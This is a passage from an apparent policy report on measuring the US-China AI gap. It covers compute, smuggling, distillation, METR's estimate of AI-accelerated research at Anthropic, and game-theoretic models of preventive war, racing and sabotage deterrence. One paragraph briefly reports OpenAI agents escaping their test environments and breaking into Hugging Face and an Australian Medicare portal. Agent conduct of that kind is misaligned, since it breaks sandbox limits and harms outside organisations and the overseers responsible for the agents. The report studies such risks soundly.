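Analysts also have to decide whether to compare countries or companies. Parrack (2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*) estimates that the United States has about 9 times as much compute as China, but that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. At the same growth rate, the national ratio implies a lag of 16 to 19 months and the company ratio a lag of 9 to 11 months. The national lag measures how long ago the United States would have had China's present total. China would take longer than that to reach the present American total if its compute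 grows more slowly, which is consistent with Parrack's description of the national lead as lasting several years. If China's total only doubled each year, for example, catching up to the present American total would take more than three years.

### What the count misses

China's own chips are the most visible part of its supply, but their quality is uncertain. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D.* (2026), Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, planned to deliver 500,000. Chan expects Chinese chips to remain far behind Nvidia's in speed and memory. If each of these 1.25 million chips did between a fifth and a half of the work of a current Nvidia chip, together they would equal 250,000 to 625,000 Nvidia chips.

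The plans may also fail. China cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so its factories make the finest patterns in several passes on older machines. This spoils many chips and raises the cost of the rest. The factories aim to increase their advanced output fivefold in one to two years, and an analyst's estimate for 2027 depends heavily on whether they succeed. Chinese chips accounted for 41% of sales in the Chinese market in 2025, but that figure doesn't measure their share of computing power.

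Foreign chips are harder to count. The US government has records of legal exports. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, in January 2026 the government began deciding licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, rather than presuming it would refuse them. Smuggled chips don't appear in those records. In July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms. He said the company had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment. Chan names smuggling and overseas computing among the likely reasons Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones, but doesn't quantify either. If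 hidden chips made up half of a company's supply, an analyst who missed them would overestimate its lag by five to six months.

Some chips may have reached Chinese companies through a gap in export enforcement. Quartz (2026) reported in May on whether Chinese AI companies had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The gap appeared after the Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would not enforce a broader rule on worldwide access to AI chips. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS (2026), responded with guidance that exporters still need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is in China.

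A company that rents chips doesn't need to buy them, even through an intermediary. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. An analyst who counts chips by location would credit these to Malaysia, and one who counts by owner would also miss Alibaba's use of them.

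### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this kind of renting. It uses licensing requirements to restrict Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company usually makes a major release every six months and expects the interval to stretch to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing.

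This expectation gives a rough idea of how much computing Moonshot has abroad. If a major release takes a fixed amount of computing and nothing else delays it, the time between major releases doubles when the company loses half its supply. The estimate is very uncertain because the sources are anonymous and Moonshot could train smaller models instead of waiting. But it suggests that a count of chips inside China would miss a large share of the computing the company uses.

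Longer intervals between releases would also increase the measured lag. Suppose each new Moonshot model is four months behind the American frontier when it comes out, and the lag then grows by a month every month until the next release. With releases every six months, the lag averages seven months and peaks at ten. With yearly releases, it averages ten months and peaks at sixteen, even though each new model is still only four months behind when it comes out.

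Z.ai's GLM-5.5 gives an early indication of the effect. The company planned to release it in November but had not done so by the 26th, and a source said the new restrictions could push the launch into 2027. The restrictions did not cause the original delay, which the same source blamed partly on American companies' defences against distillation.

Rental prices may eventually help show how much Chinese demand the rule removes. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip for an hour fell 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19, while data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. A month's price change could have many other causes.

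### From compute to months

A lag calculated from the growth of compute measures how long ago the leader had the rival's present compute. The time a rival will need to reach the leader's present ability also depends on how fast methods improve. If a rival has a tenth of the leader's compute, it can match the leader's current model once its methods are ten times as efficient, which takes about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10).

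Published estimates of the doubling time vary widely. Epoch AI's forecast for 2025 assumed five months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated about eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14, based on models released between 2012 and 2023. The table also includes a doubling time of one year. Its last column also assumes that the rival's compute grows four- to fivefold a year.

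| Efficiency doubles every | Months to catch up, compute fixed | Months to catch up, compute growing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 | 8–9 |
| 8 months | 27 | 10–11 |
| 12 months | 40 | 12–13 |
| 14 months | 46 | 13–14 |

If a rival's compute is fixed, the rate of progress in methods changes its catch-up time by more than two years. The rate has much less effect if the rival can keep adding chips, because much of its progress then comes from growth in compute. An analyst estimating how long an American lead will last therefore learns more from China's future chip supply than from a better estimate of the doubling time.

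The calculation also assumes that better methods help both sides equally, but Epoch AI points out that some save more compute the larger the training run. The main example is the Transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models. If a new method triples efficiency at the leader's scale but only doubles it at a tenth of that scale, a tenfold shortfall becomes fifteenfold in effective compute. At one doubling every five months, the wait grows from 17 months to 20, and at one doubling a year, from 40 to 47. Efficiency estimates drawn from the largest models will therefore overstate how fast a smaller rival improves.

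Experience with reasoning models suggests that the table can also overstate a rival's lag. Several companies followed o1 within months, some with several times less training compute. The table would have put a rival with fixed compute and a tenfold shortfall at least 17 months behind. OpenAI had just shown that a much better method existed, so these companies didn't have to wait for methods to improve at the usual rate. Similarly, a small academic team nearly reproduced DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But Epoch points out that even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

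### Ability borrowed from the leader

When a model has learned from a stronger model's answers, its test scores can accurately reflect its ability but still be weak evidence of what its developer could do alone. Epoch AI's best example is a set of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's answers. On a competition mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Matching the scores of the models trained on R1's answers through ordinary pretraining would have taken several times more compute on a science test and at least hundreds of times more on a second mathematics test.

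Savings over a broad range of tasks seem to be smaller, perhaps several-fold, and the evidence is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. Distillation doesn't have to use much text from the original model. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, and Epoch thinks the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

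Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's answers could have shaped only the last stage of K3's training, so the rest of its ability must have come from elsewhere. Chan considers the distillation campaigns serious but thinks they can't fully explain the progress of Chinese companies, which also publish real innovations that American researchers recognise. Z.ai says a new design lets its latest model, GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If this is true, it supports Chan's view.

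A state that stole the parameters of a leading model would gain the leader's ability overnight, with no change in its chips, power use or spending, so an estimate from those inputs would be far too low. Parrack therefore calls the American lead illusory unless companies improve their security, and says they are not on track to keep out a state. The thief would still need compute to run many copies, and its own methods and training compute to build the next model.

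In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the important question is what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese AI ability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage and the help that Chinese researchers get from American models. They focus most on distillation because they think it may matter a lot and is relatively easy to stop.

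To see why the division matters, suppose the gap is seven months of progress at the current pace and American companies then slow to half that pace.

| Source of the rival's progress | Rival's pace | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All homegrown | unchanged | 14 months |
| Half derived, and that half slows with the leader | three-quarters | 28 months |
| Half derived, and the leader cuts that half off | half | never |

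All three rivals would look the same in tests today. The division into halves is only an example, since nobody has measured the real shares and they may change over time. A slower leader might be easier to copy, because the follower would have longer to learn from each model. Delays like Z.ai's are useful evidence because they show what happens when a Chinese company loses part of the American contribution but keeps its own staff and chips.

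### Models that companies keep to themselves

Counting unreleased models also changes the estimated gap. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 and scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point more than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. That suggests a lag of less than two months. But Anthropic already had Mythos Preview in February. The forum comment *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* estimates that this alone raises the true gap to about six months.

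The comment assumes that Moonshot released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. A company that needs customers has good reason to release quickly, but outsiders can't check whether it did. Outsiders know about GLM-5.5, another Chinese model, only from leaks, and a model built for the Chinese state might not leak at all. An analyst who counts the delay between finishing and releasing American models, but assumes no such delay for Chinese ones, will overestimate the American lead.

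Sometimes an accident reveals what an internal system can do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of unwanted activity by its agents. Parrack cites these incidents as evidence of danger, but they also gave foreign governments information about OpenAI's hacking ability that no published test had provided. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of a model, so that model does not appear in any comparison based on release dates.

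Even evaluators with privileged access can disagree with a company about its own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make the same judgement with much less evidence.

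### AI that speeds up AI research

A leader can pull further ahead without more chips if its models help it find better methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure this effect. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They examined internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

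Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that the pace had about doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

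When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its acceleration look larger than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are, in which case the comparison with other developers understates Anthropic's progress.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that share applies to the rise from 1 to 1.9, then without AI's contribution Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up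 may be smaller for messier work.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold in the public version of its risk report, but called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

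#### Why faster staff don't bring equally faster progress

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains why the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview would speed up overall progress by much less. It uses the formula

research speed = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

where both quantities are multiples of their earlier level. If staff work four times as fast with the same compute for experiments, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and one-third to larger training runs, which AI does not speed up here. Overall progress is then about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3). To double it, staff would have to work 5.3 times as fast.

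The exponents are guesses, and Redwood also considers 0.3 and 0.7 plausible for labour. With those exponents, a fourfold gain in staff speed makes progress 1.3 or 2.1 times as fast, respectively. Redwood also doubts the fourfold figure and estimates that the true gain from Mythos Preview is closer to 1.55-fold, which speeds up progress by less than a fifth under the same formula.

The amount of code written is an even less direct guide. Thomas Kwa of METR, giving a personal view, considers a case where researchers spend half their time coding and cannot replace the other half with more code. If AI made coding instant, they would work at most twice as fast, however much code it could write.

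The compute term in Redwood's formula relates a rival's chip shortage to its research speed. Parrack estimates that a leading American company's 3.5-fold advantage in compute lets it do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart when their models are equally good. Redwood's formula gives about 1.8, or between 1.5 and 2.4 with the other exponents. The two estimates are not independent, but in both the advantage in speed is smaller than the advantage in chips. Epoch AI expects the advantage in speed to grow as models become more useful in research, because the company with more compute can run more copies of them.

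#### What acceleration does to the lead

If Anthropic improves its models at 1.9 times the old pace and a rival keeps to the old pace, Anthropic adds almost eleven months of old-pace progress to its lead each year. At 1.4 times, it adds about five months, and at 1.1 times, about one. The rival may speed up too, partly by using American models in its own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation would put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. That extrapolation relies on about a year of faster progress, measured mostly at one company.

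Faster progress also means that each month of lag represents a larger gap in ability. UK AISI's latest hacking tests put Moonshot four to five months behind, about the same as in July. If American models now improve 1.9 times as fast as they did before October 2025, a five-month lag equals nine and a half months of progress at the old rate. If they improve 1.4 times as fast, it equals seven months. The gap in ability could therefore be growing even if a government sees a steady lag of five months.

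## What theory says about states that cannot see the gap

A government that has only a rough estimate of how capable a rival's AI is must still decide whether to bargain, race or attack. Political scientists have built mathematical models of such decisions, most of them about armies and nuclear weapons. These models help us work out which mistakes about the gap are dangerous, though they can't measure the gap itself.

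War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some agreement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen anyway. In his example, two parties are dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. The argument assumes that they can divide what they are fighting over and that neither likes to gamble.

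### Why states may miss a better deal

One reason for war is that the two sides disagree about who would win. If both are certain of victory, war is worth $80 to each, and no split of $100 can satisfy them both. The same is true whenever each side puts its own chance of winning above 70%, because each then wants more than $50.

Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, one side must know something the other does not. It can't simply tell the other side, because a weak state would make the same claim as a strong one. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders clearly understood Russia's weaknesses in East Asia, while Russia's leaders believed Japan would not dare to attack. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan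 less likely to win.

The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to AI, where outsiders can observe data centres much more easily than algorithms or abilities. A state with a new hacking ability would have the same difficulty as Japan. It could convince a rival by demonstrating the ability, but the rival could then fix the flaws the demonstration exploited.

Secrets may not be the main cause of such disagreements. If they were, we would expect leaders to lower their estimate of their own chance of winning when an opponent refused to back down, but Fearon knew of no clear case of this. He suspected that people often reach different conclusions from the same facts because the problem is too complex for them. The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro fits that explanation, since analysts put the same public model anywhere from two to eight months behind.

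War can also break out when nobody is mistaken. Suppose two states share benefits worth $100 a year, and each values next year's benefits at 95% of this year's. All the benefits, including this year's, are then worth $2,000 today. A war would cost each state $100 and give the winner all the benefits. The states are equally strong now, but one is rising, and from next year it would win a war 90% of the time.

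War now is worth $900 to the declining state (half of $2,000, minus $100). Both states would prefer a permanent even split, worth $1,000 to each, but nobody can make the rising state keep to it. In Fearon's model the rising state makes all the offers. By next year war will be worth only $100 to the declining state, so from then on the rising state needs to offer only enough to match that. Even if the rising state gives up the full $100 this year, peace is worth only $195 to the declining state, so the declining state attacks.

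Fearon calls this a commitment problem. The declining state fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime, not a later attack by its rival. Better intelligence would not prevent this war, because both states already know exactly how power will shift. The rising state could prevent it by giving away or limiting the source of its new strength, if it could do so reliably.

### When the shift in power is uncertain

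Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model a possible shift instead of a known one. Two states bargain over a flow of benefits, and after each peaceful round either may acquire a new military technology by chance. Neither state can influence this chance or monitor the other well enough to enforce an arms-control agreement. Once one state has the technology, the other is at least as likely to acquire it as before, because it knows that the technology works and may be able to steal it.

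They find that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. States act on what they expect, so a state may attack to prevent a shift that would never have come, or wait and suffer a large one. Bas and Coe suggest that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s partly because it expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer than it did.

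To add this uncertainty to the $100 example, suppose the rising state's chance of winning either jumps to 90% next year, with probability *q*, or stays at 50% for good. Peace is then worth at most 955 − 760*q* dollars to the declining state, and war now is still worth $900, so the declining state attacks if *q* is above about 7%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a state may have reason to attack over a shift that will probably not happen.

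#### How the width of an estimate matters

Suppose the jump happens only if the rival's lead in AI exceeds 12 months, and that the government's estimate of the lead follows a bell curve. The table gives the chance that the lead exceeds 12 months under a narrow estimate and a wide one. Standard deviation measures the spread, with about two-thirds of the probability lying within one standard deviation of the expected value.

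| Expected lead | Standard deviation 2 months | Standard deviation 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.1% | 16% |
| 9 months | 7% | 31% |
| 12 months | 50% | 50% |
| 18 months | 99.9% | 84% |

With an expected lead of 6 months, the narrow estimate puts the chance far below the 7% at which the declining state attacks, while the wide estimate puts it at more than twice 7%. The rival is the same in both cases, so the government's greater uncertainty alone gives it a reason to attack. The wide estimate also leaves a 16% chance that the rival isn't ahead, so the government might attack a state that is behind it.

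A standard deviation of 6 months is not extreme, given how far errors in counting a rival's compute can shift the implied lag. Real estimates may also be lopsided, because a rival can hide its best model more easily than it can hide the release of a poor one.

Uncertainty has the opposite effect when the expected lead is already above the dangerous level. At an expected lead of 18 months, the wide estimate lowers the chance that the true lead exceeds that level from 99.9% to 84%. If a war would be so destructive that only near-certainty could justify it, the less certain government holds back. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than predicted by models in which states know the shifts in advance.

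Leaders may also believe their estimates are more precise than they are. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub argues that certainty favours peace when the evidence justifies it, but that false certainty can make war more likely. Schub finds false certainty most common when a government's diplomats do not help make the estimates, or when its leaders have no combat experience. In the table, a leader who treats the wide estimate as a narrow one is too calm at an expected lead of 6 months and too alarmed at 18 months.

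#### Attacking to keep a lead

A short lead can be dangerous because it gives the leader a reason to attack before the lead ends. Suppose the rising state would have a 90% chance of victory for only one year before its rival caught up. War during that year would be worth $1,700 to it (90% of $2,000, minus $100), while peace would be worth at most $1,145, so it would attack. Its rival can foresee this and would do better to attack first, while the two are still equal. Bas and Coe likewise find that war can break out before either state has the new technology if both expect a war once one of them has it.

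*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war and applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. After examining three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A plausible reason is that a state with a monopoly knows what it has and expects to win, while a state trying to prevent one has to act on a forecast. Their conclusion suggests that the leader's temptation to attack deserves at least as much attention as the follower's, which is the focus of most discussion of AI and preventive war. It also suggests that the leader's temptation would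 grow if the leader learned that its rival was catching up.

#### Investments that a rival can hide

Power can also shift because a state decides to invest in new weapons. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) shows that if a rival can see such an investment perfectly, peace prevails. The rival would attack before the weapons were ready, so the state doesn't invest. If the rival may miss the investment, the state may be tempted to make it in secret, so that the rival finds out only after power has shifted. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is investing.

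A state can still be tempted to start a secret programme when its rival's monitoring is fairly good. If the programme costs a tenth of what success would be worth, and a rival that discovers it destroys it but does no other harm, it is worth trying unless the chance of discovery is above 90%. The threat of attack therefore keeps the peace only when detection is very reliable or the state would lose much more than the programme if discovered.

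In a later model of nuclear programmes by Bas and Coe, the rival has an imperfect view of the programme's progress over time. Unless the two states reach a deal, the rival waits and attacks when success seems imminent. Even though both states act rationally, some programmes succeed by chance before the rival realises how far they have come, and some rivals mistakenly attack programmes that were not close to success. A government watching an AI project would need to recognise when success was imminent, which is hard even for the developers.

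### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

In the models so far, the danger is war. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), study the danger of an accident caused by haste. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster, which would ruin every team.

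The model compares teams that know nobody's skill, not even their own, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that danger rises as teams learn more about their own and their rivals' capabilities.

To see why, suppose there are two teams, each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster.

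If neither team knows anything about skill, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but its victory becomes less likely to be safe by the same amount. Neither team therefore has a reason to go below full safety, so the risk of disaster is zero.

If each team knows its own skill, a weak team knows that it can win only by taking risks. A strong team has to allow for this without knowing how strong the other team is. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at half its skill, and the average risk of disaster is 33%.

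If both teams' skill levels are public, the weaker team will abandon safety entirely whenever doing so could let it win. The stronger team can stay ahead only by keeping its own safety no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.1, safety is 0.1 and the risk of disaster is 90%. With a lead of 1 or more, the stronger team can choose full safety and still win. Close contests are common enough to bring the average risk to 42%.

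The order of the last two situations depends on the assumptions, as these results from the same rules show:

| Case with two teams | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill from 0 to 2, rival's victory as bad as disaster | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill from 0 to 1, rival's victory as bad as disaster | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Skill from 0 to 1, rival's safe victory worth half one's own | 0% | 56% | 42% |

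Complete ignorance is the safest situation in all three cases, but states can't return to it because each knows a good deal about its own AI. They can still choose whether to learn about each other. Learning raises the risk in the first case, leaves it unchanged in the second and lowers it in the third.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain why the effect can go either way. When rivals learn that they are far apart, the leader can slow down and the follower gains little from recklessness. When they learn that they are almost level, both have a strong reason to cut safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also model races in which the weaker performer sometimes wins, and find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

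The effect of publishing a measured gap therefore depends on its size. Convincing evidence of a long American lead would give American companies room for more safety work. A report that the gap has "effectively closed" would put pressure on both sides, even if it was wrong. These theoretical models assume a single finishing line and no negotiations, whereas AI companies release one model after another, so the percentages are not forecasts. But the models do show that governments can't assume openness about capabilities will make everyone safer, because information that prevents a mistaken attack could also start a more reckless race.

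### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a policy on the threat of preventive attack. They expect that a state with sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone. They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close to building it. If every government understands this, none should attempt such a project. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear powers.

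*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions a state could take against a rival's AI project. The state would begin by spying on the project and could then secretly damage its training runs. After that it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then fire missiles at them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The paper recommends that states explain this ladder to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified and accept inspections. AI systems might one day carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was following the rules.

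The main trigger they give for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies made overall progress only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

#### Can a rival see the trigger?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't watch each other's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Chips and data centres are relatively easy to see, but a better algorithm may matter as much, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Progress may also be too fast for spies to report in time, and spread over many companies and sites. Spying can itself cause a crisis, partly because a state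 that steals secrets to monitor a rival could also use them to catch up.

Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and respond too late. Arnold fears each side would conclude that it must attack first because the other is about to.

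This last fear may need qualifying, because in Fearon's analysis an advantage from striking first rules out a stable peace only if it is larger than the combined costs of war. Those costs are very high between nuclear powers. European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first in July 1914, but Fearon found no sign that they thought war inevitable for that reason alone. A first-strike advantage more plausibly makes other disputes harder to settle.

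In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to advanced AI development, compares the proposal with seven conditions for deterrence. The red line must be one that a state can't avoid crossing on the way to the forbidden result, and that its rival can monitor and communicate clearly. The rival must be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain from crossing the line, and the threatened state must take both into account when it decides whether to cross.

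MIRI thinks the red line is the weakest part. Fully automated research would come so late that a rival might have no time to react. The AI's share of the work would also increase gradually, so a state could approach the line in small steps without giving its rival a clear reason to attack. Setting the line earlier, at the abilities that make automated research possible, would create a different problem, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is usually better at AI research too.

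METR could not measure Anthropic's acceleration precisely even from inside the company, so a foreign intelligence service would have great trouble finding such a line.

MIRI also finds the case for inspections circular. States are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but they need inspections to know when sabotage is justified. A state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, but the risk of war would be much greater.

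#### Would sabotage stop a project?

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a determined state without stopping it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not end them.

A state might not notice some kinds of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are hard to predict, so an attacker could pass off the damage as bad luck. MIRI replies that developers monitor a model's performance closely during pretraining and can return to an earlier copy. The accuracy of loss forecasts supports MIRI on pretraining, but sabotage would be easier to hide in reinforcement learning, which is harder to forecast. The same uncertainty could also lead a developer to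 wrongly blame a rival for a disappointing run.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, doubt that the threat would deter anyone. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr summarises an earlier critique written with two colleagues. It argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that their intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. The critique warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". It also noted that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed by a rival. If so, the threat gives a state little reason to stop.

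#### The reply

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence. States would spy, misjudge each other and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed deterrence. Agreed escalation ladders and inspections would at least give them ways to signal alarm before a war. If a rival pressed on, it would have to spend money on protection, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

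They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact red line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyber-attack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. They think states could begin with vague warnings and clarify them through talks, or through limited sabotage if talks failed. They add that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

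The reply is convincing on ambiguity but less so on observation. A vague threat can deter a visible act. If the power grid failed, everyone would notice, and the only doubt would be how the United States would respond. But a rival may not know whether AI research has been automated, and it can't respond to something it hasn't seen.

States would have reasons for sabotage even without the policy, but a declared readiness to attack could make both sides treat unclear evidence as more urgent. Debs and Monteiro's result suggests that the threat of attack prevents the investment without being carried out when transparency is near-perfect, but leads to secret projects and mistaken attacks when transparency is poor. The proposal's stability therefore depends mainly on its inspections, which don't yet exist. MIRI proposes instead to draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their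 concentration in data centres. Those are easier to monitor, though such a line would also delay some of AI's benefits.

#### One estimate of the odds

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader. Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China, if it expects this, will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen.

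The result is sensitive to small changes in the figures. Raising each by ten percentage points would make the product 39%, and lowering each by ten would make it 15%. Delaney notes that the steps also influence one another, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to retaliate.

The first step depends on the speed of progress. If AI improves very fast, China may not notice in time. If it improves slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive lead, and China may prefer to catch up by copying. Deterrence through sabotage is therefore most plausible at speeds between these extremes.

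### If there is no threshold

Mazarr argues that superintelligence will come through very many small advances, at different times in different fields, rather than in a sudden leap, and that many of these advances will take years to produce practical advantages. If so, no single moment would let one state dominate the rest, and a small error in judging the gap would not decide whether a state survived.

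In the earlier bell-curve example, suppose the standard deviation is 2 months and a government's mean estimate of its rival's lead rises from 6 months to 8. If serious harm begins only at 12 months, the chance of it rises about seventeenfold, from 0.1% to 2.3%. If harm is instead proportional to the lead, the expected harm rises by a third. The standard deviation then doesn't affect the expected harm, so uncertainty alone gives the government no reason to attack.

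A gradual shift also makes bargaining easier, because the rising state can compensate its rival year by year. In the $100 example, the states can stay at peace if the rising state's chance of victory takes at least eleven years to climb from 50% to 90%. A shift over two or three years would still lead to war, even without a sudden jump. The case for calm therefore requires power to shift slowly as well as smoothly, and faster AI research would make a slow shift less likely.

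Nuclear weapons may slow the shift in power. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable a country's entire arsenal before that country reacted, and thinks dozens of warheads might survive an attempt. If so, a large lead in AI would change the balance of power much less than it does in the example.

Some abilities may still arrive abruptly, as Mythos Preview's hacking results suggest. Such a jump gives an advantage in one field, which supports Mazarr's expectation of uneven progress. But it could matter a great deal if that field were the security of a rival's military networks.

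Delaney agrees that no exact point marks the arrival of superintelligence and that the size of the gap is what matters, but still thinks China would probably come to fear a large gap. Gradual progress makes small errors less serious, but it also lets a state move ahead in steps that are each too small to provoke a response. A government that slightly underestimates each step could end up greatly underestimating the gap.

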